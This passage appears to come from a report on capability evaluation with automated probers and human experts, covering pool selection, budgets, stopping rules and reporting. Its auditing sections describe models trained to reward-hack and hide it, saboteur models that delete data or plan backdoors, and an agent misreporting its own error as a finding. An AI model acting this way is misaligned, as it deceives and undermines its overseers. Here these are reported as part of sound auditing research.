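| Models | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 alone | 68.6% | 77.7% |
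| AReaL alone | 66.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 and AReaL | 72.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3, AReaL and DeepCoder | not tested | 79.4% |

This is close to the comparison needed to evaluate a pool of probers, because the budget is equal and one verified success is enough. Both pairs did better than their better member. However, another comparison in the same paper gives 69.7% and 74.9% for what seem to be the same untrained pairs. The 74.9% is below Qwen3's result alone, so the gains may be no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers also note that untrained mixtures did not consistently beat single models.

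Adding DeepCoder to the pair of 14-billion-parameter models did not increase the share of problems solved, but it did increase the number of different algorithms among the correct solutions. A prober would similarly gain variety but make no new discoveries. Training the models together helped more. The 8-billion-parameter pair then solved 75.4% of the problems, compared with 73.7% for Qwen3 trained alone. Few evaluators could train their probers this way, however. AReaL's developers also appear to have started from Qwen3. If so, the pairs don't show what models from separate families would add.

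Feng and colleagues separated the effect of variety from the effect of using more models by building systems with exactly eight slots. They collected 61 models from academic researchers and filled the slots with one model used eight times, two used four times each, four used twice each, or eight different models. Averaged over four ways of combining the models, performance was 14.5% higher with eight different models than with eight copies of one.

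The baseline may have been weak for one of the four methods, which searches for better combinations of the members' parameters and can gain little when all eight members are identical. But other comparisons also favored variety. Performance rose by 18.0% when the models came from different institutions instead of one, and by 18.8% when most came from outside the United States instead of all from inside it. Differences in the models' open-ended answers were a poor guide to which models would work well together, since choosing groups by those differences changed performance by only 3.8%.

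A model's score when working alone was also a poor guide to how much it contributed to a pool. Feng and colleagues removed each of 16 models from a larger system and measured how much the system's performance changed. The correlation between a model's solo score and its contribution was below 0.18 in every setting. Adding the next-best model on a leaderboard may therefore improve a pool very little.

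These systems answered benchmark questions and often exchanged or combined their work, while probers in a pool can run separately. No published study appears to have measured how many verified discoveries a mixed pool of probers makes at a matched budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) addresses a similar problem for algorithms that search for small input changes that make a model fail. It divides a fixed number of queries among several algorithms, which it adds one step at a time to get as close as possible to what the full collection could find. The same principle can be applied to probers, but no one appears to have tested whether it would produce a better pool.

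### Choosing the members

Since neither scores nor developers' names reliably predict what a prober will add, an evaluator has to try the candidates:

1. **Pilot each candidate.** Run it on the subject at the same cost as the others. Include a second run of the current prober and a run with a better prompt. A human expert can be a candidate too.
2. **Verify and merge the findings.** Use the same verifier for every candidate, preferably a program. If it has to be a model, choose one that is unlike the candidates and the subject.
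3. **Measure the overlap.** Count how many of each candidate's verified discoveries the pool has already made.
4. **Add the candidate with the most verified discoveries of its own.** It should clearly beat the second run of the current prober.
5. **Recount and repeat.** Compare the remaining candidates with the enlarged pool, and stop when none adds more than another run of an existing member.

Suppose that prober A has made 40 discoveries and that the pilots, all at the same cost, give these results:

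| Candidate | Findings that failed the check | Verified discoveries | Already found by A | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second run of A | 6 | 38 | 26 | 12 |
| A with a list of directions | 7 | 39 | 23 | 16 |
| B, from A's developer | 5 | 45 | 31 | 14 |
| C, from another developer | 9 | 34 | 7 | 27 |
| D, from another developer | 50 | 12 | 3 | 9 |

B made the most discoveries, but it added only two more than a second run of A. C made fewer discoveries than B but added 15 more than the second run of A. That difference is more than twice the variation expected by chance (√(12 + 27) ≈ 6), so C should join the pool.

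The evaluator then has to recount, because C may have made some of the same discoveries as the other candidates. If C also made 9 of the 16 discoveries that A made with a list of directions, running A with the list now adds only 7. If B still adds 12 and a second run of A adds 11, there is no real difference between them, and the evaluator can choose the cheaper one.

Most of D's findings were false positives. If the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of invalid findings, it would have accepted two or three of D's in addition to the 50 it rejected. False findings usually look new, so these probably account for two or three of D's nine apparent discoveries. The evaluator would have to check 62 findings to get six or seven real additions. Before dropping D, the evaluator should look at why its findings failed. If D proposes good tasks but writes wrong answer keys, another model or a program could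 supply the keys. If the tasks themselves make no sense, the evaluator should drop D.

The winner's lead in a pilot is partly luck, so it will often shrink in a longer run. In a short pilot, each prober also makes mainly its easiest discoveries, which are the most likely to overlap with those of other probers. Two probers that look redundant may therefore differ in their rarer discoveries. To test for this, the evaluator can run a second pilot, show every candidate the pool's archive, tell it to avoid the tasks there, and count the verified discoveries it adds.

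## Adding human experts

In the pilot runs described above, a human expert competes with the other candidates on the tasks they propose. A person can also help in other ways. Avestimehr and colleagues distinguish three jobs: directing the prober's search, proposing tasks, and judging results. Each job has a different machine alternative, so each needs its own comparison:

| Job | What a person can add | What to compare an hour with |
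|---|---|---|
| Directing the search | An area where the prober never proposes tasks | A model's own list of areas to try |
| Proposing tasks | Tasks drawn from work or experience that few documents describe | The same money spent on another prober |
| Judging results | A verdict where no program can check the answer, or a sense of which results matter | The same money spent on a second model as judge |

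A longer run of the same prober supplies none of these, because the prober keeps its blind spots and its errors of judgment.

Directing the prober can change what it is able to find. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that guidance can break the exploration barrier if it gives the prober a real chance of proposing things it could not reach before. For example, if a prober never writes tasks in Welsh, an expert can fix that with one sentence. The prober still has to find the subject's failures in Welsh, and if its own Welsh is poor, many of its new tasks will be faulty.

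### What an hour of expert time buys

Avestimehr and colleagues also give a formula for the combined effect of the three jobs. As before, *M* is the chance that a proposal is both valid and new, and *r* is the chance that the verifier accepts such a proposal. Directing changes *M* to *M*′, and human review changes *r* to *r*′. If the directed and reviewed prober makes *G* discoveries and the person's own tasks add *H* more, the total rises by a factor of

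(*M*′/*M*) × (*r*′/*r*) × (1 + *H*/*G*).

For example, if a prober makes 1,000 proposals with *M* = 0.1% and *r* = 0.6, the expected number of discoveries is 0.6. An expert then spends one hour on each job. Directing the prober raises *M* to 0.4%, and reviewing borderline rejections raises *r* to 0.9, which brings the expected number to 3.6. The expert's own tasks add 2, for a total of 5.6. This is about 9.3 times the original number (4 × 1.5 × 1.56).

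That comparison leaves out the cost of the expert's time. In *TasteVal*, a comparison of models and experts at AI research, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) priced expert time at $119 an hour. At the 9 cents per proposal that Lu and colleagues paid, the money for three hours of expert time would buy nearly 4,000 more proposals, bringing the unaided prober's expected total to 3.0 discoveries. The expert is still worth hiring, but the gain is less than twofold.

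A better plan in this example is to pay for one hour of directing and spend the other $238 on about 2,640 more proposals in the new direction. That gives about 8.7 discoveries, if the new area does not run out of things to find. Expert time is a better value when the prober is expensive. If each attempt costs $5, an expert hour costs as much as only 24 attempts.

The formula ignores overlap between the person's discoveries and the machine's, so *H* should count only the tasks that the prober would have missed. It also counts the valid findings that review recovers but not the false ones it removes, so the example understates the value of review when the prober reports many false failures.

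Avestimehr and colleagues advise experts to propose tasks while discoveries are plentiful, direct the search once discoveries become rare, and judge results where no formal check exists. The first suggestion fits poorly with their formula, because when the prober is finding a lot, *G* is large and the expert's tasks add proportionally little. They offer the advice as a design principle and have not proved it optimal.

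### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the game that the company's auditing agents later played. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit reward models, which score a model's answers during training to imitate human judgment. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it was pursuing high scores in general. Further training taught it not to admit this.

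Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After an open-ended period, each team received one of the odd behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviors with the same cause. Only the team without access to the weights and training data failed.

Anthropic attributes the result to the training data, because the successful teams all found the small set of documents that described the errors. But even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the only team to fail would be the one without it. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

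The result is also hard to compare with the later agents' 42% success rate for merged investigations, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 99%.

The fastest win took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", then looked through the internal features that became active until one led to the incriminating documents. Anthropic later found that a semantic search of the training data with the same sentence worked equally well. The expert's valuable contribution was knowing what to look for, which is a form of directing. A prober can reuse such a query on every later subject with little extra work, so an evaluator should record what experts search for as well as what they find.

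### One person, one agent and five models

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a person and an agent working together in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, of which three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. Petri, the program that holds long test conversations, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

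The auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model, though the benign models also showed some behavior that a real audit would have followed up. Random labeling would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But the result comes from a single game with one experienced auditor.

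The agent's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The experiment shows what the person added to the agent, but the researchers did not test a person without the agent, so they could not measure the agent's contribution.

The agent's notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but the evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of these notes. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for misconduct and the rest average 2, the overall average rises only to 2.08. Bowman found the evidence in the existing transcripts by reading those with the highest scores, including the highest scores for bizarre behavior.

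Treutlein and colleagues conclude that a person is still necessary. That holds for the agent they used, but a second model that reads the highest-scoring transcripts one at a time may be a cheaper remedy. Nobody tested whether it would have caught the other two saboteurs. The agent's failure also depended on which benign models the saboteurs were compared with. All five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the benign ones had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, the scores alone would have been enough to identify every saboteur.

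The saboteurs were also easy to catch because none had learned to hide, and some stated their intentions outright. Even so, the person missed some evidence. One saboteur, given only the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," completed the sentence with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance to be much harder to catch, because each bad result looks like an honest mistake and only the overall pattern reveals the sabotage.

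### Do experts still have an advantage?

Jaffe and Sherburn found that a leading model can now choose experiments more efficiently than experts. Their benchmark has eight open-ended tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data. A model or a person described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carried it out, so the researcher's programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one processor.

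Efficiency was measured by comparing how much computing each side needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

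The 24 experts were spread over the eight tasks, so the best attempt on each task was usually the best of about three. Opus 5.5 refused one task, which the researchers treated as missing data. They barred the experts from using AI to design or interpret experiments, so the study does not show how well an expert and a model would work together.

The same study found that experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and a prober that did the same would report chance failures as real ones.

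The tasks also suited models because a quick, reliable score showed whether each experiment had helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older Claude models on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by half or more. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts were not tested with the scoring method hidden. But a prober looking for unknown failures usually works under this harder condition, with no score to show that it is getting closer.

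Epoch AI's tests point more clearly to an advantage for people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a prober settle a disagreement with an expert.

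Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a mistake that evaluators should watch for. In a pilot experiment from an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. An expert who asked why the answers were missing would have caught the error.

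That round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The standard may also favor people who already know how Epoch AI works, for instance when the task is to draw a chart in its style. Still, others report similar weaknesses. *rTaste* (2026) cites studies in which research agents were poor at judging when they had enough evidence and coding agents were overconfident about their own success.

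The evidence on new ideas is mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's gain. But Owen and Bye used only one published method and chose it because it had worked, so the comparison leaves out human ideas that failed. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' official submissions by originality, and it found no component that was new to the literature, either in those submissions or in the experts'.

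These studies mostly tested leading models, while this report is about weak probers. On four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the older Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.14 times as efficient as the experts, so the experts could match its results with about a seventh of the compute. Opus 5.0 was 1.12 times as efficient as the experts on the same tasks. An evaluator limited to a weak prober may therefore gain a lot from an expert's directions, even though one with Opus 5.5 might not.

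### Comparing what people and machines find

None of these studies reports how many verified discoveries experts make that a prober misses, or the reverse. These counts matter most for reach, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made them with experts and a prober examining the same subject.

The closest evidence comes from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts on the same challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most of them, especially where systematic exploration helped, but people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning. This suggests that people and automation complement each other, though success rates don't show whether they found the same weaknesses.

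Comparing success rates between people and machines takes care. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that participants in open contests range from experts to beginners, and that a machine's attempts cost far less than a person's. An average over all participants can therefore make people look much worse than the best of them are, and a rate per attempt is a poor measure of what each side finds for the same money.

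*Organization Matters* (2025) reports that 11 of the 15 red teamers interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. This shows that they lacked trust in those tools, but it is not evidence that the tools find less than human experts do.

Until someone publishes an overlap count, an evaluator can produce one by including an expert in the pilot from the previous section.

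### Choosing people and setting up their work

Whether to hire specialists or a varied crowd depends on the job. Judging a proof or a chemical analysis takes a specialist, and adding people without the training doesn't help. Specialists also need time to prepare, which the budget should cover. Jaffe and Sherburn paid theirs for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they began.

A varied crowd is more useful for proposing tasks about everyday life, such as how a subject handles a dialect or a local benefits system. Professional testers may overlook problems in these areas, since few of the red teamers in *Organization Matters* drew on research about users. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes open events that bring in everyday users and members of affected communities for this reason.

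A crowd is valuable for its combined findings. If 20 people each have a 5% chance of noticing a failure and work independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will notice it, which is better than a specialist's 50% chance. But if noticing the failure takes knowledge that none of them has, the crowd's chance is zero.

Experts should work alone before they discuss anything. Early discussion tends to send everyone after the same idea, so their successes become more correlated and they find fewer failures in total. It also makes capture-recapture estimates of the remaining failures unreliable, because the method assumes that the experts made their lists separately. Discussion is more useful afterward, when experts can combine partial clues or explain why they disagree about a result.

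For similar reasons, an expert who proposes tasks should not see the machine's findings at first. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* warns that relying too much on automation can weaken experts' control over their own work, and a long list of machine findings could easily set the agenda. One way to arrange the work is in two sessions:

1. Each expert investigates the subject alone, without seeing the archive, and writes down every finding.
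2. The evaluator verifies the findings and measures how far they overlap with the archive and with one another.
3. The experts then see the archive, discuss it and look for what it lacks.
4. The evaluator counts the second session's new discoveries separately.

The first session wastes some time on things the prober has already found, but without it nobody can tell what the experts would have found unaided. Bowman's audit instead started from the agent's reports, which is sensible when the job is to judge evidence and time is short. An expert who judges individual answers should still give a verdict before seeing the machine's.

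Experts' verdicts need checking too, especially on tasks they could not have solved themselves. A person can confidently judge a task that is too hard to assess in the time allowed, as the online reviewers did in Lu and colleagues' study. Experienced people also often disagree about research proposals, where there is no single right answer. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, chosen partly because experts could agree on them. Anthropic estimates that a researcher would still match the benchmark's preferred choice only 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

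When the subject is strong, an expert's errors, like errors in an answer key, can produce many false reports of failure. If the subject answers 95% of the tasks correctly and an expert misjudges one answer in ten, about two-thirds of the reported failures are false. If a second, equally accurate expert independently reviews only the reported failures, and the evaluator keeps only those both experts confirm, the false share drops to 19%.

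The evaluator can measure an expert's error rate by mixing in answers whose correctness is already known, such as proofs with one planted mistake. These test answers should be as hard to judge as the real ones and look the same. An expert who judges 30 of them without an error probably has an error rate below 10%, which may still be too high, as the example shows. Letting experts answer "cannot tell" also helps. The results they cannot judge can stay in the archive as unverified until a better check is available.

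## Dividing a budget among the strategies and reporting the result

An evaluator who has piloted several strategies still has to decide which of them to pay for. The example below is invented, including all of its figures. A baseline run cost $10,000 and made 50 discoveries. The evaluator then tried five additions at $2,000 each and counted the verified discoveries that the baseline had missed:

| Addition | Discoveries beyond the baseline | Cost per discovery | Also made by the second family | Left once the second family is in | Cost per remaining discovery |
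|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model family | 18 | $111 | | | |
| Answer checkers | 14 | $143 | 5 | 9 | $222 |
| More samples | 9 | $222 | 7 | 2 | $1,000 |
| Experts | 8 | $250 | 1 | 7 | $286 |
| Composed tasks | 6 | $333 | 0 | 6 | $333 |

There is no other overlap, so the five pilots made 42 distinct discoveries.

When each is used alone, extra samples from the original prober cost slightly less per discovery than experts, at $222 against $250. But the second family also made 7 of the 9 discoveries that came from extra samples, and only 1 of the experts' 8. Once the second family is included, extra samples become the worst choice, at $1,000 per new discovery against $286 for experts.

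The rule is to rank the possible additions by how many verified discoveries each would add per dollar to those of the additions already chosen, take the top one, and then rank the rest again. With $6,000 to spend on a similar subject, an evaluator who follows the rule would pick the second family, checkers, and experts, which together made 34 distinct discoveries in the pilots. An evaluator who ranked only once would pick extra samples instead of experts, a combination that made 29.

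The gap between 7 and 2 is less than twice the variation expected by chance (√(7 + 2) = 3), so those two pilots are worth repeating before anyone commits a large budget.

### Counting all the costs and only the real findings

The $2,000 has to cover every run in a pilot, including those that find nothing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

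Counting unverified findings also distorts the ranking. In May 2026 the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described a scan by the same model in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three as false positives. Ranking the scan by its own count would have overstated the vulnerabilities found per unit of budget by a factor of five.

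Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, far more than this scan did. As the developer points out, the tools that ran first had more bugs to find, and easier ones. An addition's ranking likewise depends on what came before it, so the ranking helps in choosing what to add next but doesn't establish which prober is best. If the evaluator in the invented example had added extra samples first, those samples would have contributed all 9 of their discoveries and the second family only 11.

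### Spending more on the same subject

The money spent on the pilots has already produced 42 discoveries. If the evaluator has money left for the same subject, they need to know what each addition would find next. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) studied this problem for power grids, where operators have to find dangerous combinations of faults quickly and can draw candidates from several sources.

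The algorithm uses the Good–Turing estimator to judge how much remains to be found from each source, leaving out discoveries that have also come from another source. It adds a bonus for sources with few attempts, because their estimates are the least certain. The algorithm picks the source with the highest total, observes the result and calculates again.

In the invented example, the second family made only 5 discoveries that nothing else made, so spending another $2,000 on it should yield at most about 5 new ones. The same amount could yield up to 9 for checkers, 7 for experts and 6 for composed tasks. The second family is still the best first purchase for a new subject, but another strategy may now be a better purchase for this one.

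A pilot can also favor strategies that start fast. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compared random test inputs with the same number written by an AI agent, on 24 programming problems. Coverage from the random inputs rose early and then leveled off, while the agent's inputs kept adding coverage. Comparing the second halves of the pilots better indicates what the next $2,000 will buy.

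A ranking also does not always hold for another subject. *autofz* (2023) chose among fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of generated inputs, based on how each performed during the run. A fixed selection of fuzzers did about as well as this method on the programs its designers had used to choose it, but fell behind on a different set. Running a small pilot on each new subject is therefore safer than reusing an old ranking.

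### When the ranking fails

Ranking one step at a time works because the more an evaluator has already found, the less another addition usually contributes. If the lists of discoveries are known and every addition uses the same amount of the budget, this method always makes at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, as many discoveries as the best possible selection. *Greed is Still Good* (2018) describes this as a classic guarantee. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extended the idea to cases where each result is known only after the choice is made.

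The method can still miss the best selection when different runs can make the same discovery. Bubeck and colleagues give a small example, adapted here to probers. Prober P always makes discovery 1. Prober Q makes discovery 1 in 40% of runs, discovery 2 in another 40% and nothing in the rest. Prober R is like Q, but with discovery 3 in place of discovery 2. With two runs available, the ranking picks P and then Q or R, for an expected 1.4 discoveries. Running Q and R instead gives an expected 1.44.

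The loss can be much larger when two additions work only together. A prober may be able to compose tasks too long for it to answer, and a checker may be able to verify answers to such tasks but have few hard tasks to work on. In the invented example, checkers and composed tasks add 15 discoveries for $4,000 when the evaluator tests them separately. Together they might add 30, which separate pilots would never reveal. The evaluator can avoid this by piloting the pair as a single addition. Five additions form ten pairs, so it makes sense to test only those in which one addition supplies something the other lacks.

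Unequal costs cause another problem, which *CAGE* (2026) treats as a separate version of the selection problem. Suppose $2,000 is left, and one addition costs $200 and makes 3 discoveries, while another costs $2,000 and makes 20. The small one costs less per discovery, but buying it leaves too little for the large one. An evaluator should check whether a single large purchase would find more before following a ranking by cost per discovery.

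Counting discoveries equally also makes no sense if one matters far more than the rest. Suppose the experts' 8 discoveries include one serious ability, such as breaking into a bank's network unaided, and the evaluator decided beforehand to count a serious discovery as 20 ordinary ones. The experts' total is then 27, which moves them from fourth place to first. One such discovery could be luck, so other experts should repeat the pilot.

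Someone has to rate how serious each discovery is, and a model may be able to do the first sorting. Carlini and colleagues found that human reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 software vulnerability reports. If only the worst case matters, the evaluator doesn't need to count discoveries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) divides a budget on this basis, using small samples of queries from a cheap model and an expensive one to forecast which will produce the single query most likely to draw out a particular output.

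### When to stop

What an evaluator can say at the end depends partly on why the search stopped:

| Reason for stopping | What the evaluator can say |
|---|---|
| The budget ran out | The subject has at least these capabilities and failures |
| The cost of a new discovery passed a set limit | This prober would probably need more than that amount to make another discovery |
| The estimated chance of a new discovery fell below a set level | Few of this prober's further attempts would find anything new |
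| Several runs failed to find one particular ability, which the prober does find in planted targets | The subject probably lacks the ability, if it would be as easy to find as the planted one |

The evaluator should set the limit before the run and apply it to a long enough stretch of results. For example, if the last $2,000 produced only two discoveries, the prober's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per $2,000.

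The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to how soon the next one will come. *STADS* reports a run in which the fuzzer AFL looked for new paths through the code of an image library. After 12 hours, the latest new path was 18 minutes old. But AFL had followed 447 paths exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, which put the estimated wait for the next new path at about a minute and a half. After 24 hours, the latest path was 31 seconds old, but the estimated wait had risen to 15 minutes. Six more days of running raised the estimated share of reachable paths found from about 98% to 99.7%.

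Such estimates can be too optimistic when earlier results guide the search. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research showing that existing methods greatly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs in fuzzing guided this way. An evaluator who relies on such an estimate should leave a wide margin for error.

For a particular ability, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how much a failed search should change one's mind. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a run reports the ability when the subject has it, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that a run reports it when the subject does not. Each independent run that reports nothing multiplies the odds that the subject has the ability by

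(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>).

Suppose a prober finds the ability in 60% of runs on planted targets and falsely reports it in 5% of runs on controls. Each run in which the prober reports nothing multiplies the odds that the target has the ability by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. If the odds start even and missing the ability would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator needs six such runs to bring the odds below 1 to 100.

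The result depends heavily on *q*<sub>1</sub>. If the real ability is harder to find than the planted one and a run would reveal it only 20% of the time, the same six runs reduce the odds only to about a third of what they were. The runs also have to be independent. Kaur stresses that an investigator who asks a hundred questions, choosing each based on the previous answer, has completed one run. A second run has to start from scratch.

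### An exhausted prober or an exhausted subject

The discovery rate may be falling only because the prober is nearing what Avestimehr and colleagues call the exploration barrier, even though much remains to be found in the subject.

Claude Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg, one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. According to Carlini and colleagues, every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. Even a long period in which those fuzzers found nothing would therefore not have shown that the code was free of vulnerabilities.

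An evaluator can tell the two apart by spending part of the remaining budget on a prober from a different model family. If the original prober finds nothing with its next $2,000 and the second makes 11 discoveries for the same money, the original prober was exhausted. If the second also finds nothing, the subject may have little left to find, or both probers may be missing the same abilities. The evaluator can also test a prober on planted targets. If it cannot find a planted ability of some kind, its failure to find other abilities of that kind is poor evidence that the subject lacks them.

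### What to report

Evaluators have no agreed format for reporting such results. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, said that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, criticizes some developers for claiming scores "above human average" without saying which humans they mean. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful cases and trials.

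A short report on a prober needs at least seven entries:

| Entry | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Prober and tools | Model versions, prompts, tools and token limits for each arm |
| Budget by arm | $10,000 for the baseline and $2,000 for each of five pilots, including failed runs and checking; the evaluator fixed these amounts beforehand |
| Raw output | 620 reported findings from the pilots, 310 of them from extra samples |
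| Distinct verified discoveries | 50 from the baseline and 42 more from the pilots |
| Overlap | The second family's 18 include 5 of the checkers', 7 of the extra samples' and 1 of the experts' |
| False-positive check | A second checker reviewed every finding; it also rejected all 60 false findings planted as a test, so it probably accepts fewer than 5% |
| Kinds of capability no arm could have found | Persuading people over several weeks; anything in a language that neither the probers nor the experts know; tasks that need more tokens than the limit allowed |

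Extra samples made only 2 discoveries that no other arm made, though they account for half of the raw output. If the report left out the overlap between arms, a reader might think that extra samples were the most productive addition.

The report should also define what it counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If there is room, it is also useful to report how serious the findings are and how often each one recurs in independent trials, as *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests.

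A report with these entries supports the claim that five additions at $2,000 each confirmed 42 discoveries that the baseline run had missed. It does not show that we have found nearly everything the subject can do, because even if all five additions had stopped finding anything new, the subject could still have abilities of the kinds in the last row.
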